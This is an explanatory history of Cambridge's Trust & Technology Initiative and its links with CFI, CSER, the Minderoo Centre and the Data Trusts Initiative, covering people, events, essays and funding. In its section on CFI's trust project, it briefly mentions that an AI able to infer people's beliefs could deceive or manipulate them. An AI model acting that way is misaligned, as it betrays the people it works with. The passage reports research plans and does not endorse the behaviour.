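# The Cambridge Trust & Technology Initiative and its links with CFI, CSER and other Cambridge centres

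## What was the Trust & Technology Initiative, and what kind of body was it?

The Cambridge Trust & Technology Initiative was a research network at the University of Cambridge. It began work in 2018 and studied trust and distrust in digital technology, and the power of those who build and own it. Its members included computer scientists, lawyers, sociologists and engineers. They kept their posts in their own departments, and held talks and symposia and produced short publications under the Initiative's name. Three better-funded Cambridge centres worked on related subjects: the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and, later, the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy.

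The Initiative had a coordinator, a modest budget and volunteers, whereas a research centre has its own money and its own staff to carry out a programme of research. In its launch booklet, the Trust & Technology Initiative (2018) described itself as a network and a "big tent", and offered to connect researchers, help them with funding proposals and act as a gateway to Cambridge for outside partners. The Initiative's *Digital Future(s)* (2020) states that its members' interests and projects guided what it did. Papers by its committee members therefore normally belonged to their own departments or centres, which makes the Initiative's links with the centres easy to overstate.

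### A Strategic Research Initiative

The Initiative was formally a Strategic Research Initiative (SRI). Cambridge groups its faculties and departments into large units called Schools, and the University's Research Policy Committee launched the SRI scheme in 2010 for subjects that cut across Schools. Earlier SRIs covered subjects such as cancer, energy and neuroscience, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Cambridge Strategic Research Initiatives*.

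Academics propose an SRI and the Committee decides whether to approve it. Under the University of Cambridge's published terms, the status lasts for a renewable three years, the Committee reviews each initiative every year, and the award usually includes funds for a coordinator and some activities. When the Committee opened a new call in October 2020, the award was £55,000 a year, enough for a coordinator and some events but far too little for a research team. The Initiative's award dates from 2018 and may have differed, but the 2020 figure gives a sense of its scale. The University of Cambridge's *Call open for expressions of interest for new Strategic Research Initiatives (SRIs)*, from 2026, offers £65,000 a year for five years, with a possible three-year extension.

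An SRI could become a permanent body, as the first ones did in 2016 when they became Interdisciplinary Research Centres. By the October 2020 call, Cambridge had twelve of these centres and only four SRIs. *Digital Future(s)* dates the Initiative's SRI status to 2018–2020, a single term.

The scheme also has a second category, the Strategic Research Network, which links an academic community but doesn't have the SRI's further task of planning new research capacity and partnerships. Soon after the launch, the alumni office called the Initiative a "strategic research network" in the University of Cambridge's *Join the discussion*. This was probably loose wording, since the Initiative's own publications use the SRI title throughout, but it is arguably the more accurate description of what the Initiative did. The launch booklet's list of activities (building capacity, strengthening knowledge transfer,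 influencing research and policy agendas) follows the official aims of the SRI scheme nearly word for word, and is better read as what the University wanted from an SRI than as a record of results.

### From a Mozilla grant to the launch

Laura James, an engineer and entrepreneur in residence at the Department of Computer Science and Technology, helped to set up the Initiative. In a July blog post, *Trust and Technology* (2018), she wrote that the work had started earlier that year and announced a research grant from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. Mozilla (2018) chose eight proposals from more than 115 applicants. It listed James as principal investigator at the "Trustworthy Technologies Initiative", so either Mozilla made a mistake or the name was not yet final.

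The grant paid for a project on the meaning of trust. James and her colleagues had found that computer scientists, social scientists and policymakers misunderstood one another when they used the word, and they planned to survey the research and collect case studies that all of these groups could follow. They ruled out a universal definition from the start, reasoning that cultures and communities differ too much in their experience of trust. The Trust & Technology Initiative's project page, *Talking about trust*, describes trustworthiness, meaning that a technology or organisation is honest, competent and reliable, as a more valuable concept than trust. James's post credits this emphasis to the philosopher Onora O'Neill, and the launch booklet reprinted part of O'Neill's 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC. O'Neill argued there that people need trust because no guarantee is complete, so it is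 important to place trust well, using evidence about the person or institution being trusted.

The initiative launched publicly at Robinson College on 20 September 2018. Both the programme, the Trust & Technology Initiative's *Trust & Technology Launch Event* (2018), and the advance notice, the University of Cambridge's *Trust & Technology Initiative Launch*, give that date. A podcast published on 21 September, the Corsham Institute's *Trust and Technology* (2018), also places the launch in that week. The copy of James's talk on her blog seems to conflict with this, since it carries a November date and begins with the words "last week", but she most likely reposted an older text. The afternoon had sessions on technical systems, on society, and on law and policy. The outside speakers included Danny Sriskandarajah of the civil-society alliance CIVICUS and Malavika Jayaram of Harvard's Berkman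 Klein Center.

### Trust, use and power

James's *Launching the Trust & Technology Initiative* (2018), the text of her ten-minute talk in the opening session, is the clearest early account of what someone inside the Initiative wanted it to do. She began by questioning the aim that the Initiative's name might suggest, arguing that more trust is not necessarily good. In her view, people should sometimes distrust a technology, use it cautiously or not at all, and hold its providers to account.

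She then separated trust from use. Companies like to measure use because users are easy to count, but the number of users is a poor measure of trust. At an event the year before, James had heard nearly everyone agree that Amazon's Echo speaker listened all the time and sent what it heard to Amazon. About half of them had one at home anyway, for music and kitchen timers. People can also file tax returns on a government website without trusting the government or the website.

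Her larger claim was that the public's complaints about personal data, hate speech and automated work were at heart about the power of a few corporations. She thought teaching ethics to individual technologists would help only a little, because a firm's business model, supply chain and incentives limit what anyone inside it can change. She wanted the Initiative to look five to ten years ahead, at power and accountability. She was personally keen on new forms of ownership, including a larger role for the public sector and for commons (resources a community holds jointly).

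The distinction between use and trust has held up well. Frens Kroeger, a trust researcher at Coventry University, made the same point in his essay for *Digital Future(s)*. He argued that many studies presented as measuring trust actually measure adoption, although some people adopt a technology they do not fully trust and others decline one they do trust. James's claim about power is weaker. She used NotPetya, a 2017 ransomware attack that cost companies such as the shipping group Maersk nine-figure sums, as one of her main examples, to show that years of cost-cutting had left systems fragile. But that fragility came from bad incentives, which could harm an industry of small firms just as badly.

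John Naughton, a historian of the internet who sat on the steering committee, gave a better example to support the same conclusion. His *The political economy of trust* (2018), written shortly before the launch, describes Onavo Protect, a virtual private network (VPN) app that Facebook offered to some of its users. A VPN sends a person's internet traffic through an encrypted channel, which normally makes public Wi-Fi safer. Facebook promised that the app would keep users' data safe, but the app also routed their traffic through Facebook's own servers and logged which apps and websites they opened. Facebook's commercial interest had turned a security tool into a means of watching its users. Apple decided in August 2018 that the app broke its rules on data use, and Facebook withdrew it from Apple's store. Naughton concluded that a technology's political economy may matter more than its technical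 properties.

### Themes

James was speaking for herself, and the official programme was wider than her talk. On its website the Trust & Technology Initiative set out three themes:

- the relations between technology and society, including what trust is and how technology carries it;
- rigorous technical foundations for secure, safe and resilient computer systems;
- applications in particular sectors, such as transport, healthcare, finance and manufacturing.

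The 2020 essays illustrate what each covered. On technology and society, Kroeger proposed that every study should ask who trusts what, and in what respect. A passenger may trust a self-driving car to avoid a crash but doubt that it will keep personal data private, while a cyclist on the same road wants a different assurance, so asking people whether they "trust" such cars combines several questions. Under technical foundations, Jat Singh described "reviewability", an idea his group took from the law governing public bodies' decisions. The operators of an algorithmic system keep records from before it is commissioned, through its design and use, to its consequences, so that an overseer can judge the whole process without a full explanation of the system's inner workings.

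The sector essays even covered crime. Alice Hutchings of the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre asked how newcomers to an illegal online market build a reputation when nobody will trade with a stranger. She and her colleagues examined about 190,000 contracts from two years of trading and found most newcomers began with small currency exchanges and worked up from there as others came to trust them.

AI was a minor part of the Initiative at first. The 2018 booklet places it under technical foundations, next to data platforms and robotics. By 2020 the organisers described the Initiative as particularly engaged with AI's effects on society and with dominance, power and responsibility in the digital world, which brought its declared interests close to those of CFI and the Minderoo Centre. Most of the booklet containing this description still covered other topics, including disinformation, sensors and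 secure hardware.

### Who ran it and what it produced

Simon Moore, a professor of computer engineering, and Singh, who works between computer science and law, co-chaired the Initiative. *Digital Future(s)* lists six executive committee members for 2018–2020, but they did not all serve at once. There were five at the launch and four in 2019. Besides the two chairs, the members were James, who gave part-time support in the first year; Jennifer Cobbe, a legal scholar who coordinated the Initiative from its launch; Andrea Lorenz, who coordinated it in 2020; and the sociologist Ella McPherson. All but McPherson worked in the Department of Computer Science and Technology.

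The steering committee was much broader. It had twelve members at the launch and fifteen by the next year (Trust & Technology Initiative, 2019). Its members came from engineering, mathematics, law, sociology, psychology, medicine, the business school and several policy centres, and a few also held posts or advisory roles at CFI or CSER.

Most of the Initiative's activity consisted of events. A year after its launch it held a half-day symposium at Churchill College, with sessions scheduled on automation, innovation and democracy (Trust & Technology Initiative, 2019). The University of Cambridge's *Trust & Technology Initiative events* also lists seven lunchtime talks at the Cambridge Brew House between October 2018 and October 2019. During the pandemic the Initiative moved online. In June 2020 it announced two webinars a month for the summer with Cambridge Judge Business School, under the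 title "The digital (dis)comfort zone", and in November it followed these with a series on AI and data science.

There was also a student reading group on law, technology and society. Cobbe convened it with Christopher Markou of the Faculty of Law, and it was open to undergraduates and postgraduates from any discipline (Trust & Technology Initiative, *Reading Group*). It met on Thursdays in the Law Faculty's moot court, with three readings a week (University of Cambridge Faculty of Law, 2019).

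The Initiative published three printed booklets, with fifteen pieces for the launch, eight for the 2019 symposium and eleven in 2020. A separate online collection on COVID-19 added sixteen more, on subjects from contact-tracing apps to central bank digital currency. Most of the booklet pieces are a few pages long, and many summarise research the writers did elsewhere. Hutchings's essay, for example, reports a conference paper she wrote with six colleagues. The Mozilla project came closest to being the Initiative's own work.

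### The three centres

CSER is the oldest of the centres. The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn founded it in 2012 to study and reduce the risks of human extinction and other global catastrophes. They announced it before they had long-term funding, according to a 2013 progress report, *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study*. By its own account, CSER took on its first postdoctoral researchers in September 2015 and grew to a full-time team of fourteen. Its main funder is hard to identify. The EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* records a little over $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by June 2022, which is too little to have sustained a team of that size for long.

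CFI was founded with a single grant. In December 2015 the University of Cambridge (2015) announced £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust for a centre on the opportunities and challenges of AI, in both the short and the long term. CFI opened in 2016 with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. CSER's executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, helped to develop the proposal, but CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) describes CFI as a stand-alone centre.

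The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy began as a five-year programme at Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH), with money from the Minderoo Foundation. It provides research for policymakers and regards the unchecked power of technology companies as a major threat to democracy and the natural environment. In July 2026 it joined forces with another Cambridge body, and the Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership's *Bringing responsible AI and business leadership together* (2026) reports a new gift of £3 million over three years from the foundation.

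Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) wrote in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center* that CFI's grant was meant to last ten years. That comes to about £1 million a year, roughly eighteen times what an SRI could expect under the 2020 call.

| Body | Type | Start | Funding | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust & Technology Initiative | Network with SRI status | 2018 | University SRI award (£55,000 a year in the 2020 call); Mozilla grant | Trust, distrust and power in digital technology |
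| CSER | Research centre | 2012 | Main funder unclear; over $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by June 2022 | Risks of human extinction and global catastrophe |
| CFI | Research centre | 2016 | £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust | Opportunities and challenges of AI |
| Minderoo Centre | Research centre, at first within CRASSH | In operation by June 2022 | Minderoo Foundation | Power and accountability of technology companies |

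## Which people, events and projects linked it with CFI and CSER?

The Initiative's links with CFI and CSER ran mostly through individuals, since Cambridge academics often hold several posts at once.

### Committee members

The Trust & Technology Initiative's 2020 booklet, *Digital Future(s)*, included a short biography of every committee member. Three of the fifteen people on the steering committee mentioned a role at CFI or CSER, but none of the six on the executive committee did.

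Adrian Weller, a machine-learning researcher in the Department of Engineering, was CFI's programme director for Trust and Society. Jess Whittlestone, who worked on AI ethics and policy, was a senior research associate at CSER. She is the only committee member the booklet lists under either centre. Adrian Kent, a quantum physicist, sat on CSER's scientific advisory board.

According to biographies the Trust & Technology Initiative published a year earlier, Whittlestone was then working at CFI, where one of her interests was how policymakers and the public could come to trust AI to the right degree. Weller led CFI's work on trust and transparency and also advised CSER. Over the two years, both had ties to both centres.

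This count shows that some of the Initiative's members knew the centres' work at first hand and could pass on news and invitations. It doesn't show that they did so, or that either centre sent them as its representative. Kent, for example, would have been a natural choice for the committee even if CSER had never existed. The 2019 booklet contains a piece on S-money, his design for a digital token that protects its users' privacy and guards its issuer against fraud. This is work in cryptography and has little to do with catastrophic risk.

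The count also misses people such as Julian Huppert, a former MP for Cambridge who directed the Intellectual Forum at Jesus College. He stated no post at CFI or CSER, but he helped to open CFI's 2017 symposium on trust. Neither centre was represented on the executive committee, which is more informative than the count because that committee included the chairs and coordinators who organised the Initiative's work.

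### Events in 2017, 2018 and 2019

CFI addressed trust before the Initiative existed. On 14 July 2017 it devoted a day of its annual conference to a symposium with Jesus College, whose programme is *Trust in the Age of Intelligent Machines* (Jesus College, Cambridge, 2017). Weller and Huppert gave the welcome. Onora O'Neill, whose account of trustworthiness the Initiative later adopted, gave the keynote on trustworthiness, followed by a conversation with Huppert. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security engineer, gave the keynote on security and the law, in a session that CSER's co-founder Martin Rees chaired.

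Many of these people also took part in the Initiative. Weller and Huppert joined its steering committee, and Anderson was on the programme for its launch fourteen months later.

The next event was a series of five seminars at CFI. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Trust and AI Seminar* lists them on Wednesdays from 9 May to 20 June without giving a year, but the weekdays fit 2018. Jacopo Domenicucci, a doctoral student in philosophy, and Rune Nyrup, from the Department of History and Philosophy of Science, ran the series. They wanted researchers from different disciplines to discuss how people could develop appropriate forms of trust in AI. Each speaker chose a short paper for everyone to read beforehand.

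Jennifer Cobbe, the Initiative's coordinator, was the first speaker. CFI gave her affiliation as "TTSRI" (Trust & Technology Strategic Research Initiative), so it already treated the Initiative as an institution four months before the public launch. The exchange went the other way in September, when the Initiative's launch programme included a short talk by Nyrup and a one-minute talk by Domenicucci. Domenicucci also appears in the Initiative's people directory. This is the best evidence of regular contact between the Initiative and CFI, although it concerns only three people, all fairly junior.

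The Initiative held its own symposium on 19 September 2019. An advance notice, ORG Cambridge's *fyi* (2019), lists seven confirmed speakers, including Whittlestone for CFI and Catherine Rhodes, then CSER's executive director. The other five were two sociologists, a lawyer, a college research fellow in AI and a county councillor. Rhodes's inclusion is the clearest sign that anyone leading CSER took an interest in the Initiative.

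The Initiative did not hold any of these three events jointly with CFI or CSER, but the events had speakers in common. CFI was responsible for the first two, and the Trust & Technology Initiative (2019) advertised the third as "our symposium". The Initiative named its partners when it had them, as it did for its 2020 webinars with the business school, so the absence of CFI's and CSER's names from the 2019 publicity probably means that neither centre helped to organise the symposium. The Initiative also listed none of its lunchtime speakers under CFI or CSER.

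### CFI's trust and transparency project

The Initiative's website gives a stronger impression of joint work than the events do. The heading of its *AI trust & transparency* page adds "with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence". The researchers wrote the text below it in the first person, and it describes a CFI project with three strands but mentions no task for the Initiative.

Transparency was about understanding how an AI system reaches a decision. Neural networks learn from data, and genetic algorithms evolve a solution through repeated variation and selection. Both can do a task well without producing a chain of inference that a person can follow. The researchers planned to study how to make the reasons for a prediction or decision interpretable.

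Reliability concerned systems that work well in training and then meet different conditions in the world. One approach was to develop methods of learning and inference that supply proofs of their own accuracy. This idea came from formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. Another approach was to have the system monitor its surroundings, and raise an alert and switch to a fallback if conditions moved outside the range in which it was known to work.

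The trustworthiness strand drew on psychology. Studies of people suggest that empathetic trust may depend on a "theory of mind", the ability to infer what others believe and want. An AI with this ability might work better with people, but it could also use what it inferred to deceive or manipulate them. The researchers planned to explore both possibilities with psychologists.

This is an unusual meaning of trustworthiness. The Initiative followed O'Neill in using the word to mean honesty, competence and reliability. A theory of mind guarantees none of these, since successful con artists also read other people very well. The transparency and reliability strands were much closer to the Initiative's approach, because they would give people evidence for deciding when to rely on a system.

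### The research directory and the 2020 notices

The Trust & Technology Initiative listed fifteen groups and projects in its research directory, including three from CFI and CSER. "AI: Trust and Society" belonged to CFI, while "AI: Futures and Responsibility" and "Mid-term AI Futures" belonged to both centres.

AI: Futures and Responsibility describes itself as a collaboration between those two centres and doesn't mention the Initiative. Its researchers study how AI might affect society in extreme or long-lasting ways. They look for measures that would help across many possible futures, then work with governments and companies to put them into practice. According to its *Futures and foresight*, one of its projects explores the social effects of AI that falls short of human-level intelligence. All three directory entries were the centres' own work. By listing them, the Initiative acted as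 the gateway it had promised to be and helped outsiders find the centres' research.

In December 2020 the Initiative announced on its news page a new master's degree in AI ethics, which CFI was helping to launch for working professionals such as engineers, policymakers and health administrators. In April that year it had announced there a report on trustworthy AI by "leading researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and other organisations". Readers could easily assume from this description that the Initiative was involved.

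*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) argued that the ethics principles AI companies had adopted were weak because they were not binding and outsiders could seldom check whether companies followed them. It proposed "verifiable claims", statements about an AI system or its development that evidence could support or refute. It noted that airline passengers rely on an infrastructure of technology, laws and institutions, and that an aircraft manufacturer's publicity about safety would not be enough. Its ten recommendations included outside audits, rewards for people who find bias or safety faults, records that let an investigator trace how a system behaved, and security features in the chips that run AI.

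Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield, two of the five lead authors, listed both CFI and CSER as their affiliations, as did Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. Weller, also an author, listed the University and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Frens Kroeger, who wrote for the Initiative's booklet later that year, listed Coventry University. None of the authors listed the Initiative as an affiliation. CSER's announcement, *Leading researchers co-author unique report proposing ten mechanisms*, lists CFI among the organisations behind the report, but not the Initiative.

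The report's subject, though, was very close to the work of the Initiative's chairs. Its audit trails resemble the records that Jat Singh's group wanted operators to keep, and it also covered secure hardware, Simon Moore's field. There is no sign in the list of affiliations that it was a joint project.

### Whittlestone and Avin on the near and long term

CSER researchers Whittlestone and Avin contributed an essay to the Initiative's 2020 booklet. They argued that research on the effects of AI had split into two clusters, and that the limits of both were becoming clear. One studied harms from existing or imminent uses of AI, such as biased algorithms, and the other studied the existential risks of AI as capable as a human.

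They objected that work on present harms tends to come too late. Widespread concern about algorithmic bias and data privacy followed well-publicised mistakes, including racial bias in software that rates people for parole, and data breaches in a collaboration between the AI company DeepMind and the Royal Free Hospital in London. As AI spreads into more important systems, mistakes do more harm and become harder to correct.

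Work on human-level AI has the opposite fault. Whittlestone and Avin thought the extreme risks were improbable but worth preparing for. However, the arguments about these risks are abstract and depend on broad assumptions, so they give little guidance on how to build, use or regulate AI today.

Whittlestone and Avin explained the two faults using the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described in 1980. People can't predict a technology's effects before it is well developed, and by the time they can see the effects, it is often too late to change them. Whittlestone and Avin suggested that looking 5 to 15 years ahead might avoid both problems, because current research trends would supply some evidence and the effects would not yet be entrenched.

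They had several mid-term AI issues in mind, including two dangers that don't require human-level AI. Language models could run fake personas online until people no longer knew what information to believe, and machine learning could control critical infrastructure, where an accident might kill many people.

Whittlestone and Avin also acknowledged in the essay that such research is difficult. Forecasts need technical experts, because ordinary intuition is a poor guide to how future systems will behave, but they also need a wide range of other people who can say what might go wrong in their own fields. Existing methods tended to provide one or the other, so Whittlestone and Avin called for new ways of combining them. They wanted the field as a whole to become more varied, without every research group having to change its focus.

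The argument's weak point is that nothing guarantees a period in which people have both enough knowledge of a technology and enough control over it. Collingridge described knowledge growing while control shrinks. A ten-year forecast could still be too uncertain to act on when companies have already made the investments that decide the outcome. Whittlestone and Avin claimed only that there may be a "sweet spot", and whether one exists probably differs from one use of AI to the next.

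Stephen Cave, CFI's director, and Ó hÉigeartaigh had already objected to the same division in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, arguing that the two sets of issues have many connections and that it is a mistake to see them as separate. Whittlestone had made part of the essay's case as a CFI researcher in May 2018, before the Initiative's launch. According to Digital Watch's *Building trust for beneficial AI* (2018), she told an audience that AI policy had to anticipate problems without reacting too late or falling for hype. The ideas in the essay therefore came from the centres, and the Initiative gave them another outlet.

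*Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, by Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), takes a rival approach and rejects the timeline altogether. It argues that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" conflate four dimensions: how capable an AI system researchers have in mind, how far into the future its effects reach, how certain those effects are and how extreme they are. Biased hiring software, for example, is a present technology with well-documented faults, but the inequality it causes could last for generations. On this view, "mid-term" is another vague label on the same timeline. Whittlestone put her name to both this paper and the essay, so she presumably saw no conflict between them. They are compatible if the four dimensions serve to describe research and the essay recommends which research to do next.

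Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas offered a more political solution in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They borrowed from constitutional law the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a rule but not on the reasons for it. For example, a campaigner against biased welfare software and a researcher worried about human extinction might both support outside audits of AI systems. The two groups could then cooperate without waiting for a new field of mid-term research. But this would do little to reveal problems that neither group had noticed, which was the main purpose of the essay.

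The 5-to-15-year window opened in 2025, so in 2026 it seems to describe the present more than the future. AI: Futures and Responsibility already describes language models doing useful work on AI research.

### Where the subjects met

The Initiative and CFI overlapped most on the question of when people have good reason to rely on a machine. Weller's project at CFI studied how AI systems reach decisions and when they fail. The Initiative's chairs, Singh and Moore, worked respectively on the records and legal duties of organisations that use such systems and on the hardware the systems run on. The two kinds of work complement each other, since an overseer can do little with an interpretable model if its operator keeps no records.

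Their interests otherwise differed. The Initiative covered a lot of technology unrelated to AI, whereas CFI concentrated on AI and, according to the University's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), looked decades ahead.

CSER had less reason than CFI to be interested in most of the Initiative's work. The Institute for Technology and Humanity, which now houses both centres, gives CSER's concern as extinction or collapse. A payment system or a medical algorithm can be untrustworthy and do serious harm without risking either. Many of the dangers CSER studies, such as pandemics, are also not mainly about digital technology.

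The Initiative's interests overlapped with those of CFI and CSER on threats to society as a whole from AI or false information. In their essay, Whittlestone and Avin cited a 2020 report on "epistemic security", roughly a society's ability to make decisions based on reliable information. Avin and Ó hÉigeartaigh had written the report with four others. Disinformation was also one of the Initiative's subjects. Laura James had wanted the Initiative to look five to ten years ahead and focus on corporate power. Whittlestone and Avin looked a similar distance ahead, and the first danger they described was that AI would concentrate power in technology companies and lock in extreme inequality.

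## How did it relate to the Minderoo Centre and other Cambridge groups?

The Minderoo Centre was much closer to the Initiative in subject than CFI or CSER was, but the two barely overlapped in time. Naughton, the internet historian on the Initiative's steering committee, writes on his website that he and Steven Connor, the director of CRASSH, founded the centre in 2020. The Initiative's term as an SRI ended that year, and the centre did not launch formally until September 2021.

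### What the two bodies studied

The Initiative's research directory describes the centre's plans in the future tense, so the entry probably dates from the centre's first months. In it, the Trust & Technology Initiative presents a programme of research on what digital technology means for constitutional democracy, which would supply evidence to policymakers. The centre planned to concentrate on five subjects:

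- public ignorance of technology's effects, which it would counter partly by building up journalists' expertise with the *Financial Times*, the *Guardian*, the *Observer* and the *Economist*;
- the future of work;
- the environmental impact of digital technology;
- trust and accountability in the technology industry;
- digital tools that had given new energy to democracy in Europe.

The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Annual report 2021-2022* lists four themes: public understanding, work, the environment and trust. Under the trust theme, the centre planned to explore alternatives to existing digital infrastructure and to the ways companies make money from it. Laura James had made a similar argument at the Initiative's launch.

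Both bodies also worked on disinformation, but they approached it differently. The Initiative had a special interest group on the subject, which Rory Finnin, a scholar of Ukrainian studies, helped to convene. In the 2020 booklet he argued that fact-checking could not solve the problem, because disinformation entertains people and gives them a sense of belonging. His group promoted online games that "inoculate" players by showing them the tricks before they meet them outside the game. Such games may well protect the people who play them, but they do nothing about a platform's commercial reasons for spreading false material. The Minderoo Centre focused on institutions. It was a partner in a Royal Society report of January 2022 that recommended measures for governments, technology platforms and universities. Its executive director, the sociologist Gina Neff, joined a call for an international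 panel on the information environment, modelled on the UN's climate panel.

The Initiative had engineers who designed computers, unlike the Minderoo Centre, whose researchers in 2022 came from subjects such as sociology, politics and media history. Simon Moore, the Initiative's co-chair, worked on CHERI, a processor design that stops programs from using memory they have no permission to access. Attackers often break into systems through this kind of unauthorised access. Moore wrote in the booklet that CHERI had taken more than ten years and 150 researcher-years of effort, and that a programme to bring it into use had £70 million from the government and £117 million from industry. Phillip Stanley-Marbell, another engineer on the steering committee, studied computers that treat sensor readings as exact. A self-driving car can perform billions of calculations a second on a wrong measurement,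 so he wanted hardware that keeps track of the uncertainty.

The centre had paid staff and a sustained interest in work and the environment. Neff and researchers at Oxford wrote a report with three international organisations on how AI affects women's working lives. The centre also published twelve short pieces on the environmental costs of digital convenience, and Naughton led a team that made an animated film about the emissions from producing smartphones. The film put the responsibility on manufacturers rather than their customers.

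The Initiative also addressed the environment. In the 2020 booklet, the sociologist Jennifer Gabrys described a pilot project on environmental data that citizens gather themselves, for example with sensors. She asked who controls such data and what people can do with it, whereas the centre asked how much damage the technology itself causes.

### Shared people

Naughton is the strongest personal link, since he co-founded the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy and went on to chair its advisory board. The centre's origins, however, lay in CRASSH. According to the centre, he had co-directed two research projects there, one on conspiracy theories and democracy from 2013 to 2018 and one on technology and democracy from 2014 to 2016. He was thus working on the centre's main subject four years before the Initiative existed. David Runciman, a professor of politics who worked with him on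 both projects, joined the centre's advisory board, and Hugo Leal, a researcher on the conspiracy project, joined its staff.

The other link is Jennifer Cobbe, who coordinated the Initiative until 2020. In April 2024 the Minderoo Centre listed her as an affiliate. Her interests in the power and business models of technology companies suited the centre well, but the tie was loose. She still worked in the Department of Computer Science and Technology, and was one of thirty affiliates across several continents (Minderoo Centre for Technology & Democracy, 2024). Apart from Cobbe and Naughton, nobody from the Initiative's two committees was on the centre's list of staff, affiliates and advisers, not even Jat Singh, whose work on accountability was very close to the centre's.

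### An experiment in overseeing a technology company

Of the essays in the Trust & Technology Initiative's 2020 booklet, "A new model for oversight of technology companies?" by Julian Huppert, the former MP on the steering committee, would have fitted best in a Minderoo Centre publication. Huppert favoured stronger laws, arguing that any organisation with too much power can do immense harm and that nobody can be sure its next leaders will be as well-meaning as its present ones. But he thought law was a blunt instrument, because it sets only a minimum standard and large companies find ways around complicated rules. He wanted companies to have a reason to do better than the law requires.

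His example was DeepMind Health, the medical arm of the Google-owned AI company DeepMind. The company expected people to object to Google getting health data, so it appointed nine independent reviewers, with Huppert as chair. They signed no confidentiality agreement and could see anything except confidential patient data. They chose what to investigate, had a budget to commission their own studies, and published an annual report that the company could not alter. Following Onora O'Neill, Huppert reasoned that a company that wants trust should show that it is trustworthy, and that the evidence should also reveal if it isn't.

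The reviewers hired a security firm to examine Streams, an app that helped doctors at the Royal Free Hospital spot acute kidney injury sooner. The firm checked everything from the code to the physical security of the data centre, and the reviewers published the results in full, including a few minor faults. They also took their own legal advice on DeepMind Health's data agreement with the hospital. The lawyers concluded that the company had not broken the law, and Huppert wrote that the UK's data protection regulator later agreed, while finding serious failings at the hospital. In the same booklet, Whittlestone and Avin used this partnership as an example of a privacy problem that people noticed too late.

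The panel drew up twelve principles for technology companies in healthcare, several of them about market power. For instance, a company should make its systems work with its competitors' systems, and should not use its position to extract excessive profits from the public sector.

Huppert called the results "a mixed bag". The panel improved how the company worked but failed to show that the company was trustworthy. Journalists were used to sanitised reports, so they took small criticisms as signs of something worse. The public had no particular reason to accept nine appointed people as its representatives. Because the reviewers had refused confidentiality agreements, they could not learn what was happening at Alphabet, Google's parent company, even though Google's power had been people's original concern.

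The experiment ended after two and a half years, when a reorganisation split DeepMind Health between DeepMind and Google. Neither used a similar panel afterwards. This is a more serious problem than any on Huppert's list because, as his own warning about future leaders implies, the panel had great freedom only as long as the company wanted it to exist. An independent panel can therefore add to legislation, as Huppert intended, but it is a poor substitute for it.

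The Minderoo Centre focused more on legislation. In October 2021 it held a two-hour workshop with the parliamentary committee examining the draft Online Safety Bill. The workshop was about how companies could build safety into their services from the start. In written evidence, the centre asked for clear definitions of harm and clarity about the regulator's powers. The centre says many of its recommendations appeared in the committee's report.

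### The Data Trusts Initiative

Another Cambridge project tried to give people representatives with legal duties towards them. Data protection law already gives individuals rights over information about themselves, such as the right to see it, but few people have the time and knowledge to use those rights. In a data trust, a group of people pool their rights, and trustees decide for them who may use the data and for what. The trustees have a legal duty to act in the members' interests, which DeepMind Health's reviewers never had towards patients.

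The Data Trusts Initiative set out to test this idea. The University of Cambridge's *New Data Trusts Initiative will spearhead community-focused data governance* lists the initiative's co-chairs as Neil Lawrence of Cambridge, who later worked on ai@cam, and Sylvie Delacroix of the University of Birmingham. Cambridge's Department of Computer Science and Technology hosted the project, and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity that supports work on AI and data, funded it.

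The project had a similar name to the Trust & Technology Initiative but was not part of it. It had its own leaders and funding, and the University presented it as part of Lawrence's wider research on machine learning. The two shared a department, and the Trust & Technology Initiative listed the project in its research directory. In December 2020 the Trust & Technology Initiative also publicised the project's first call for funding applications, describing the project as a joint venture between the department and colleagues at Birmingham.

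The Data Trusts Initiative's *Developing a data trusts research agenda* (2021) describes the seven research projects that came out of that call. Heleen Janssen, who also held a post in Amsterdam, was the only researcher with a Cambridge affiliation. The others worked in places as far apart as Graz and Quebec. Janssen and Delacroix were part of a team studying whether people can hand their data rights to someone else, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation neither forbids nor clearly allows. A data trust has little bargaining power if the law does not let its trustees use their members' rights. Other projects examined countries whose legal systems have no close equivalent to an English trustee's duty of undivided loyalty.

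Two of the projects grew into pilots, which Gardner (2022) announced on the department's website. One was in Brixham, a fishing town in Devon, where two architects wanted residents to decide together how to use local data, for example on health or the environment. The other, Born in Scotland, concerned data from pregnant women and their children and explored how to give young people a say in research that had enrolled them at birth.

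A third pilot studied people who had opted out of sharing their medical records. NHS Digital had planned to collect patients' records from family doctors across England automatically, but the NHS paused the scheme after more than a million people opted out within a month. Devaney (2023), a healthcare lawyer at the University of Manchester who led the pilot, explained that mass opt-outs can bias medical research, since those who leave may differ from those who stay. For instance, 7% of Londoners opted out, compared with 4% of people in the North East and Yorkshire. Her team used surveys, interviews and focus groups to ask people why they had opted out and whether a data trust would give them enough control to change their minds. This was a sensible place to start, because a trust is useful only if people who distrust the existing system are willing to join it.

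### Policy, business, law and cybercrime

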